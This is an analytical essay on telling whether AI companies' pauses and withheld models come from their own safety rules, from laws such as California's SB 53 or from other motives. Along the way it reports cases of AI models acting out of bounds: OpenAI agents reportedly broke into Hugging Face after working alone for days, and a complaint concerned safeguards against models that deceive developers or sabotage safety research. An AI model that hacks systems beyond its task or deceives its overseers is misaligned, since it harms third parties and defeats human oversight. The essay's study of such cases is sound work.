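Tech Trenches compares Anthropic's promises with its valuation over time. Investors valued the company at around $4 billion when it first promised to pause, $183 billion in September 2025, and $380 billion in February 2026, when it withdrew the promise. On 1 June, Anthropic said it had filed confidentially for a share offering. Tech Trenches doesn't claim that money caused the change and says that a timeline can't show what people intended.

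That caution is justified, because Anthropic's valuation rose at each of these dates. Whenever the company had rewritten the policy, it would have done so at about its highest valuation yet. The probability of this pattern is close to 1 whether or not greed drove the rewrite, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the pattern is almost no evidence either way. Anthropic was also worth far more in May 2025, when it added the Level 3 safeguards, than in 2023.

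Better models make Anthropic more valuable and also bring it closer to the thresholds in its policy, so its valuation and the pressure on the rule would have risen together even if no investor had read the policy.

The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on military use. The shared date is weak evidence that Anthropic was trying to please the Pentagon when it abandoned its promise to pause. The company could hardly have produced a 19-page rewrite in response to an ultimatum from that day, and it refused Hegseth's terms two days later.

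The timing of two smaller edits to Anthropic's policy also looks suspicious, though it may be a coincidence. Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research on 2 April 2026, five days before it announced Mythos Preview, and revised a threshold for biological and chemical weapons on 26 May, two weeks before it put Fable 5 on sale. But it published five versions of the policy between February and July and released models frequently, so some edits would have fallen just before a launch by chance. The May revision also does not appear to have been a simple loosening. In February the threshold covered models that could significantly help a team make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. By July, as Anthropic worded it, a model had to be able to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists, which is a harder test to meet, but the weapons only had to be about as destructive as COVID-19.

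Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out the research threshold supports the critics more than its valuation does. If the company's promise was only going to last while it was easy to keep, we would expect the company to rewrite it when the trigger came close, which is roughly what happened. If the company had instead come to believe that pausing alone was useless, it could have rewritten the promise at any time after it lost hope that competitors or governments would follow. But people also tend to reconsider a rule when they are about to apply it, whatever their motives. Dated drafts of the change would help distinguish these explanations, as would messages in which investors or executives estimated what a pause would cost.

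### Crediting earlier restraint to a rule

An investigator who wants to know whether a rule explains a company's past caution should look at what happened when the rule mattered:

| What happened to the rule | Example | What it tells about earlier restraint |
|---|---|---|
| No model came near the trigger | Anthropic's baseline safeguards, 2023 to early 2025 | Almost nothing, because the company gave up little by complying |
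| A model came near the trigger and the company complied | Level 3 safeguards for Opus 4, 2025 | Earlier preparations were probably due to the rule, at least where complying was affordable |
| The company rewrote the rule before a model reached the trigger | The promise to pause, 2026 | The rule deserves little credit, because nobody knows whether the company would have kept it |

The rewrite counts against any argument made before 2026 that Anthropic could be trusted to pause because it had promised to. It does not show that Anthropic's earlier caution was insincere, because neither the delay of the first Claude nor the decision to withhold Mythos Preview depended on that promise.

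### November 2026

Anthropic's new policy faced a serious test within nine months. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus for the company's share offering. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research, and on 10 November it wrote that it had done so. One way to meet the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the usual rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic decided it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. It said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have crossed it.

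METR, which had seen an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the company's figures. It thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic had withheld some of its forecasts from the public report, saying they could help competitors, so outsiders cannot properly check the November decision.

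Still, declaring the threshold met in a prospectus was against Anthropic's immediate interest, because it told potential investors about a serious risk. The declaration also shows how much the February rewrite mattered. Under the 2025 policy, once a model dramatically accelerated AI research, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards before it could continue training or releasing such models. Under the current policy, it does not have to stop, except in the cases that depend on competitors. The company plans ambitious security research, detailed logging of its AI development, more tests of its models and safeguards, and reports that outsiders can review.

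On 30 November, Amodei nonetheless announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He had already argued in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers must slow how quickly they improve their models. But in early November, ABC News had reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

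Amodei called the company's steps voluntary and unilateral. If that description is right, the pause was a discretionary safety judgment and not the result of a commitment. But Anthropic has also promised to delay if it meets the research threshold while clearly in the lead, and it may have privately concluded that it was. In that case, the pause should end when a competitor catches up, even if Anthropic's safeguards are no better. If Amodei's stated reason is the real one, the pause should end when the safeguards are ready, even if a competitor has already released something similar.

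The autumn pause weakens the harshest interpretation of the February rewrite, that Anthropic dropped its promise only to avoid ever slowing down. It also weakens Anthropic's defence of the rewrite, because the company had argued that a lone developer might make the world less safe by pausing, and then it paused some of its own work alone. But it may simply have wanted to decide case by case, and a release pause still lets its researchers use the models.

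The pause may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news and that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community. Although Anthropic could not have counted on the jump, it could have expected the pause to win back some of the critics.

Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time. In October, Anthropic said it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework may be a proposal for governments. If it contains promises by Anthropic, the most informative would be a promise to delay even when a competitor does not, because Anthropic withdrew that promise in February.

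## When law or government requires the same restraint

Amodei called Anthropic's pause of November 2026 voluntary. The company's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 was clearly voluntary, because no American law governed when a developer could release a chatbot. By the end of 2026, California could fine large developers for breaking their own safety rules, and the federal government had ordered one company to cut off customers and asked another to limit a launch.

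Legal pressure usually leaves dated records, such as statutes, directives, regulators' letters and settlement terms, though some are easy to overlook. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), for example, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that he had secured concessions from OpenAI during its restructuring, including a commitment to prioritise safety. Those concessions may partly explain OpenAI's later caution.

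### What California made enforceable

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

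A company must also publish a report on each new model by the time of release, including summaries of its risk assessments. By default, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about following its framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

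The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Anthropic took in $1 million in less than 40 minutes at the revenue rate it reported in February 2026. The fine alone would therefore rarely explain an expensive delay, though a lawsuit also brings subpoenas and bad publicity.

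SB 53 lets each company decide when its framework requires a pause. A company has to keep a promise only until it changes its framework, which it can weaken if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its broad promise to pause, less than eight weeks after such promises became enforceable. Legal risk may have been another reason for the withdrawal, though there is no direct evidence of this and the potential fine was small. Dated legal advice about the rewrite would be worth finding.

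The EU AI Act imposes comparable duties. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that includes a policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, describes such a policy as mandatory under the Act, though strictly the Act requires the risk management rather than the policy itself. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Act as passed delayed these fines until August 2026. A company with $14 billion in annual sales could owe $420 million, so fear of liability is a more plausible motive in Europe than in California. A company worried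 only about European fines might delay a product only in Europe.

Keeping an expensive promise is now weaker evidence of commitment, because the company may be avoiding a lawsuit. But SB 53 may help investigators determine the company's motive. A company that redacts a required document must keep the full version for five years, and employees who work on critical risks can report violations to the Attorney General. If such a report contributes to a company's decision to punish the employee, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. This is the test from Doyle's case with a higher standard of proof.

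### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group argued that the framework required safeguards at this level against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place.

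OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, which it believed this one lacked. It had already explained this in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on release day. It wrote in a note there that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and would clarify the intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

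Parts of the system card make OpenAI's position look weaker. The company acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use could not prevent harm well enough to count as an adequate safeguard. It had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI had applied its safeguards against hacking because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High level, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

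The note suggests that somebody at OpenAI had compared the release with the framework's wording before the critics did. SB 53 gives companies a reason to publish such explanations, since it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but an honest company might have published the note without the law. Either way, the prospect of a fine did not lead OpenAI to delay the model. OpenAI could have protected itself by amending the framework before the release, but it didn't, which suggests it either believed its interpretation or noticed the problem late.

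In February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and California has announced no finding on the complaint. The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after reportedly working alone for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that his group made a second accusation in September, that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including some on loss of control.

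### A letter three days before a pause

On 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. They said the company might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and demanded "an immediate and significant response". Three days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some internal work on Astra.

The letter makes legal exposure a more serious explanation for that pause. The letter probably wasn't the reason OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability, because the framework already called for such tests. But it may have made the company quicker to act on the results and keener to announce that it had. Safety experts had told Nolan in July that the models behind the break-in appeared to meet the framework's Critical threshold, which requires a halt. If OpenAI had then carried on with Astra as usual, it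 would have given the attorneys general a possible example of a broken promise. A recommendation to pause Astra from OpenAI's safety staff, dated before 4 August, would help show that the company would have paused without the letter.

Two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the bill in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing and to strengthen security. A company that adopted its controls only because the law required them would be unlikely to ask for more law. But a company already paying for such controls benefits if its competitors have to pay too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez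 that the proposal could protect OpenAI from newer competitors and still be necessary. The law's revenue threshold would exempt the smallest of these competitors unless legislators lowered it.

OpenAI's August measures did not prevent a lawsuit. California subpoenaed the company in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued it in mid-November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta also accused the company of obstructing state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). These are allegations, but the case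 may force OpenAI to disclose what its lawyers and safety staff told executives that summer.

### An order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

The federal government began the summer with a voluntary scheme. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a framework for testing models with advanced hacking ability. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

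Ten days later, the government used a different power, export control. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a directive, received on 12 June, that required the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said the examples it had seen exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the directive on 30 June.

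Most of the public record of the order comes from Anthropic, the company it restricted. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, an entry in a database of government measures, lists only Anthropic's statement as a source and marks it as non-official. Outsiders therefore can't compare Anthropic's description of the directive with the directive itself. But Anthropic had little reason to invent an order that took its newest product off the market three days after launch. It also claimed no credit for the suspension and argued that the order was a mistake.

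Anthropic also cut off Americans, which the order did not require. To keep serving them, it would have had to know which users were American. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality. Without such controls, a complete shutdown was probably the only safe way to comply at short notice, so the wider cutoff is not evidence of extra caution.

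OpenAI's case that month is harder to classify. On 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies instead of the public. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a source, that two White House offices had asked for the limit because of security concerns. According to The Information, Sam Altman gave his staff the same explanation two days before the launch and said complying was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the preview at the government's request and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

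Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had warned OpenAI not to release the model without approval. No published order required OpenAI to wait, and the executive order had disclaimed any power to demand approval. But Anthropic's models were still offline when OpenAI agreed, so OpenAI had a recent example of what the government could do to a company whose release it disliked.

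OpenAI also gave a safety reason in the same announcement. GPT-5.6 had not reached the Critical threshold, but the company wrote that tests couldn't capture every way people might use it, and that this was partly why it chose a phased release. It also said it was restricting an especially fast version to selected customers while it added servers. So OpenAI might have begun with a smaller release anyway, though perhaps not one limited to 20 companies.

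The timing of the preview's end is better evidence of its cause. The administration cleared a broad launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released the models to the public two days later. At least the last days of the delay, therefore, would probably not have happened without the government's request.

### Two tests

An investigator can first ask whether the restraint began before the company could have expected the legal duty. If it did, the duty can't have prompted it. Anthropic's Level 3 safeguards pass this test. The company applied them in May 2025, before either the European or the Californian duties took effect, and the policy behind them dates from 2023. Its continued use of them is now weaker evidence, because California's SB 53 requires it to follow its framework. Its decision to keep them when it rewrote the framework in February 2026 is stronger evidence,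 because the law would have let it remove them.

The second test is whether the company held back more than the duty required. The extra restraint is evidence of another motive only if it didn't also make compliance easier or safer. Anthropic's complete shutdown did make compliance easier or safer, so it isn't evidence of another motive. Both tests should cover informal requests as well as laws, because otherwise GPT-5.6's limited release would look entirely voluntary.

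| Restraint | Did it begin before the duty or request? | Did it go further? |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes | Yes, since neither law's duties applied yet |
| Withholding Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No earlier duty or request is known, since SB 53 enforces Anthropic's framework and the framework did not require this | Yes |
| Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | No | Only as a way to comply |
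| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | No | Perhaps, if OpenAI would have phased the release anyway |
| Astra pause, August 2026 | No, SB 53 was in force and the attorneys general had written | Partly, since OpenAI said its approach had to go beyond its framework |

Anthropic's November pause came about two weeks after California sued OpenAI. Bonta had said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both companies, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026). Anthropic could reasonably have worried about being sued next. But California accused OpenAI of developing and testing models without enough protection, and postponing sales alone doesn't answer that charge. Fear of a similar lawsuit would explain Anthropic's delay in training better than its pause in releases.

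## Which cases are counted and which are remembered

Anthropic's November pause made headlines, as GPT-2, Claude Mythos Preview and Astra had before it. People who argue about whether AI companies keep their promises mostly cite famous cases like these, which are a poor sample. Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases people know about differ systematically from all cases. If restraint that looks principled gets more attention than other restraint, anyone who counts the cases they remember will overestimate how often principle was the cause.

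Suppose AI companies hold something back 40 times. Ten of these acts happen because of a company's rule, and the other 30 have other causes, such as a shortage of servers. Eight of the ten become known as principled decisions. So do six of the 30, because the company gave safety as its reason and nobody could show otherwise. Rules therefore explain 57% of the 14 acts known as principled decisions, but only 25% of all 40 acts.

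Studying each famous case more carefully would not fix this. An investigator who correctly identified the cause of all 14 would still get 57%, because they never heard about the 26 acts that would lower the figure.

In this example, 57% is the right starting probability for a case already famous as a principled one, but not for a company's next delay. Using it for the next delay can cause a large error. The hypothetical memo that earlier raised the probability of a rule from 25% to 67% would raise it from 57% to 89%. An investigator who starts from 57% because a case is famous can't also count its fame as evidence.

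### How restraint becomes famous or disappears

Companies choose which of their delays to announce and have little reason to announce unflattering ones. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity, called the Mythos announcement a "PR success, if nothing else" in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. In the same article, Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". OpenAI made no such announcement about its text watermark, and the public learned the details from a leak. A list compiled from company announcements would have included Mythos and missed the watermark.

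Outsiders usually can't count the models that a company never trains or quietly drops. Google's refusal to release its chatbot Meena became known largely because a former product manager talked to reporters. Such early decisions can involve the largest sacrifices. But companies probably abandon most models because they perform badly or cost too much, so nobody can say whether the uncounted cases would make the industry look more principled or less.

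A company's later success or failure also affects how people remember its restraint. Google and Anthropic both held back chatbots in 2022. Google then had to catch up with OpenAI and came to look timid, while Anthropic prospered and its delay became a standard example of giving up revenue for safety. Neither company knew in 2022 how the market would develop, so the later results are poor evidence of why either company held back.

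Caution can also look foolish later if nothing terrible happens. *Mythical monster* (2026), an article about Mythos, recalls that OpenAI at first declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models followed "without unleashing Armageddon". But a reasonable precaution can turn out to be unnecessary. If a company holds back ten models that each have a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and later releases them all, it should expect its caution to look foolish about nine times. In hindsight, people may conclude that the caution was a publicity stunt, but a harmless outcome isn't evidence of what the company believed when it decided to hold a model back.

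The opposite error is to miss sincere restraint that nobody announced. In late 2022, OpenAI built Voice Engine, a model that can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company tested the model internally and began showing it to policymakers in the summer of 2023. A researcher listing withheld voice models that June would have included Voicebox, which Meta had just announced, but missed the unannounced Voice Engine. OpenAI may not have finished Voice Engine by then, so its silence doesn't prove that its restraint was sincere. But a company can't be seeking public credit for restraint it tells nobody about, so cases like this are especially useful for studying motives.

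If unannounced restraint is common, the famous cases in the example with 40 acts can instead understate the role of rules. Suppose that only two of the ten acts caused by rules become known as principled, because companies treat compliance as routine, while 12 of the other 30 do. Rules would then explain only 14% of the famous cases but 25% of all cases. We can't tell from famous cases alone whether they overstate or understate the role of rules.

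### Three voice models that a headline forgot

Major developers appear to have deemed systems too dangerous for the public more often than Scientific American reported, judging by three voice models. In April 2026 the magazine wrote that no major developer had done so since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019. By that count there were only two such cases in seven years, both famous.

Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023. It could copy a voice from a sample as short as two seconds, according to TechRadar's *Meta says its new speech-generating AI tool is too dangerous to release*. Meta said it would not publish the model or its code "because of the potential risks of misuse", though The Independent noted that the company didn't name specific harms. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Microsoft had withheld VALL-E, an earlier voice model, from the public for a similar reason.

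Microsoft was vaguer in 2024 about VALL-E's successor, VALL-E 2. Microsoft's web page *VALL-E Family* called the model "purely a research project" and said the company had no plans to put it in a product or give the public more access. The page also warned that people might use the model to impersonate someone or fool voice-identification systems, but it didn't give this as the reason for withholding the model. Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* nevertheless said the model was too dangerous to release. The reporter seems to have supplied a principled motive that the company had only hinted at.

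OpenAI gave a clearer reason for holding back Voice Engine, its voice-cloning tool. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024), it wrote that it was choosing "to preview but not widely release this technology at this time" because of the potential for misuse. It was particularly worried about elections. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of New Hampshire voters had recently received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Speech Technology reported in *OpenAI Holds Off on Voice Cloning Tech for Now* that OpenAI had been ready to release Voice Engine before it decided to wait.

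| Model | Company's stated reason | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voicebox (Meta, 2023) | Potential risks of misuse | No known release |
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, 2024) | A research project with no product planned; risks listed separately | No known release, but Microsoft sells voice copying with a newer model to approved customers |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, 2024) | Potential for misuse, especially in an election year | OpenAI sells voice copying to eligible customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker's consent |

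Voicebox contradicts the magazine's claim on any ordinary reading, because Meta is a major developer and withheld the model because people might misuse it. Voice Engine is a partial exception. OpenAI was already using it for ChatGPT's voices, which it had hired actors to record, and withheld only the ability to copy anyone else's. VALL-E 2 is a doubtful case, since Microsoft may never have wanted to sell it. The claim could still be true if "system" meant a company's most capable general-purpose model, but the magazine didn't say that. Voice models were side projects for these companies, which probably helps explain why people forgot them.

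OpenAI also wrote that it was acting in line with its "voluntary commitments". If it meant the promises that it and six other companies made to the White House in July 2023, they were probably not the reason it held back Voice Engine. OpenAI had built the model months before making them. The promises covered models more powerful overall than the industry's best, and OpenAI itself called Voice Engine small. For synthetic audio, they called for methods such as watermarks, which OpenAI said it had added, so it could apparently have sold the model widely and still kept that promise. The decision therefore looks like a discretionary safety judgment, perhaps combined with fear of lawsuits or embarrassment.

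OpenAI's later actions make the concern about misuse more believable. The American election took place in November 2024, but BGR reported in 2025 that Voice Engine was still unreleased more than a year after its announcement. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced wider access to OpenAI's custom voices, but only for eligible customers. By autumn 2026, according to its developer guide, OpenAI let any API customer create a voice from a written description but still restricted voices copied from recordings. A company that was only waiting for the technology to work would have had little reason to treat the two differently. Start-ups had been selling voice cloning since before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI also gave up some business.

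Microsoft changed course more visibly. *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* advertises custom voices made from a few seconds of audio, and the *MAI Voice 2 Model Card* says customers must apply and pass a review before they can copy a voice. These safeguards address the impersonation Microsoft had warned about. But Microsoft may also have had no suitable product in 2024, and its description of VALL-E 2 as research fits that explanation equally well.

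### Scoring promises in bulk

A researcher can avoid relying on famous cases by choosing a set of companies first and then checking all of them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the 16 companies that had made those commitments by July 2024. It divides eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities or pays outsiders who report flaws. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

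The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple met 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, with an average of either 17% or 23%, because the paper gives Palantir no points in one place and full marks in another.

Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. This applied the same standard to every company, but one that secured its models well and published nothing about it got the same zero as one that did nothing. The study therefore selected cases by disclosure rather than fame. The researchers acknowledge this and note that a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

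Even perfect scores would not show that the promises had changed anything. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full scores for marking AI-made audio and images, but many of them didn't make models that produce either. Every company reported what its models can do, which any seller would want to do anyway. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed that September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. Von Stein found this problem with treaties, where the states that signed were already behaving well.

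The share of its promises that a company keeps can be a poor measure of how much those promises changed what it does. For example, two hypothetical companies each make ten promises. The first was already doing nine of the ten things and never does the tenth, so its compliance rate is 90% even though its promises changed nothing. The second was doing none of them and starts doing four because it promised to, which gives it a compliance rate of only 40%. To tell these companies apart, a researcher needs to know what each was doing before it made its promises and what it would have done without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish reports that would help researchers find this out.

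None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company delayed or withheld a model, so the scores are better evidence of promise-keeping in general than of restraint. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) comes closer to covering restraint. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, partly by surveying them. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators that they weighted as they saw fit.

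Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 points on a scale where a C is worth 2. OpenAI got 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute also reported that all four top companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. It concluded that at some companies, stated commitments were an unreliable guide to safety practice.

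The overall grades are too broad to show why a company held back. Anthropic scored 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Over the next six months it withdrew its main promise to pause and then withheld Mythos Preview, but its score fell by only 0.01, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The index had added two indicators in another area, so the two editions aren't strictly comparable, and the experts may have had good reasons for both grades. But someone who saw only the overall scores couldn't tell that Anthropic had weakened its rules or withheld a model.

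In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts studies restraint more directly. It looks for cases in which people or organisations could have gained a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because it would harm others. This definition sensibly excludes companies that were only protecting themselves or had nothing to sell. For each case, AI Impacts aims to record how much value they gave up and what caused the restraint.

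The project's sampling is its weak point. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, then choose a promising one to study. All three methods favour cases that somebody already remembers as restraint. Such a collection can show that restraint is possible and suggest what may cause it, but it can't show how often those causes work, because it leaves out people who had the same concerns and went ahead.

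### Who approved the pledge?

Researchers can also test a promise before anyone knows whether the company will keep it. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement committing its signatories to run their companies for the benefit of customers, employees and others as well as shareholders. The association described it as a move away from putting shareholders first. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, asked who at each company had approved signing it.

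Boards of directors normally vote on a company's most important decisions, so a chief executive who thought the statement would change the company substantially would be expected to take it to the board. Bebchuk and Tallarita wrote to 173 companies whose chief executives had signed the statement, and 48 gave a clear answer about who had approved the decision. At 47 of these, the chief executive had approved it without a board vote, and one company said its board had approved it. Two companies volunteered that the statement affirmed what they were already doing.

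More than two-thirds of the companies didn't answer, but Bebchuk and Tallarita see no reason to think those companies' boards were more likely to have voted. That seems right, since a company whose board had approved such a popular statement would have had good reason to say so. A stronger objection is that some chief executives may have meant what they signed and considered a vote unnecessary because their companies already complied, but then the statement still didn't cause the good behaviour. A later check of company documents, reported by Board Agenda (2021), supports the sceptical view. Among companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's own board, 68% made no mention of stakeholders (everyone with an interest in a company).

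A researcher could easily put the same question to each of the dozen AI companies with a safety framework, asking who approved it and whether anyone estimated what a delay would cost or changed a launch plan to allow for one. A board vote would be only weak evidence of commitment, because boards also approve things that cost nothing. But if a company had promised to halt its main product in some circumstances and its directors had never discussed the cost, it would be hard to believe that anyone expected to keep the promise.

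This approach largely avoids the problem of fame, since researchers can put the question to every company that made a promise. But it can't explain any particular delay. A chief executive who signed a pledge without much thought might still keep it later, after employees and customers had started to rely on it.

### Building a fairer sample

A fairer study would start from a list of decisions rather than a list of delays. Researchers would first choose the companies and the period, and define what counts as a decision point, such as the end of safety testing for each new model or the renewal date of each large contract. They would then record every decision, including the uneventful ones. Fixing the list in advance would stop them from adding cases that later became interesting or leaving out those that became embarrassing.

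Researchers counting cases of restraint would need to decide beforehand how to treat partial releases. OpenAI sold speech made with Voice Engine but withheld the model's ability to copy voices, so one researcher could count the model as released and another as withheld. Recording each ability separately would avoid this disagreement.

The releases that went ahead matter as much as the delays. Suppose researchers record 100 decisions, in 40 of which the company held back:

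| | Held back | Went ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule called for restraint | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No rule called for restraint | 24 | 56 | 80 |

Companies held back in 80% of the cases where a rule called for it and in 30% of the others. If they would have held back 30% of the time even without a rule, six of the 16 delays in the first row would have happened anyway, and rules caused about ten. If the researchers had collected only the 40 delays, they would know that a rule applied in 16 of them, but not whether it mattered. The same 40 delays could have come from 100 decisions in which rules called for restraint 40 times instead of 20. Companies would then have held back in 16 of those 40 decisions and 24 of the other 60, which is 40% in both groups, so the rules would appear to have had no effect.

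The estimate of ten may still be too high because rules mostly apply to the most dangerous models. Even without a rule, worried executives would probably hold those models back more often than others. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing models with similar test results at companies with different rules.

Voice cloning would be a manageable place to start, because many companies have had the ability and decided differently about it. xAI lets customers create up to 30 custom voices for free and use them immediately. A year after withholding VALL-E 2, Microsoft published the code of another speech model, VibeVoice, on 25 August 2025. Microsoft (2025) says it removed the text-to-speech code 11 days later after finding that people had misused it, and cites its commitment to responsible AI. A list of delays might include the removal as an act of principle but would miss the release,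 which a list of decisions would include. Microsoft presumably held the same principle when it released the code.

Judging motives is harder than recording decisions. The judges should see only documents dated before the decision, with the company's name removed where possible, so that they don't know whether the model proved harmless or the company grew rich. Two people should judge each case separately and estimate the probability that each motive alone would have been enough. They will often disagree, since Wang and colleagues disagreed on about a quarter of much simpler questions. They could then judge the case again with later testimony, such as Brin's admission about Google, which would show how much hindsight changes their verdicts.

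Anyone who knows the field would recognize a case like GPT-2 even with its identity hidden, so the method would work best on obscure decisions, or on new ones that researchers judge as they happen. It would also depend on companies handing over documents they would rather keep private. The summaries of internal risks that California requires may help a little if the state let researchers read them, because they could reveal models that never went on sale.

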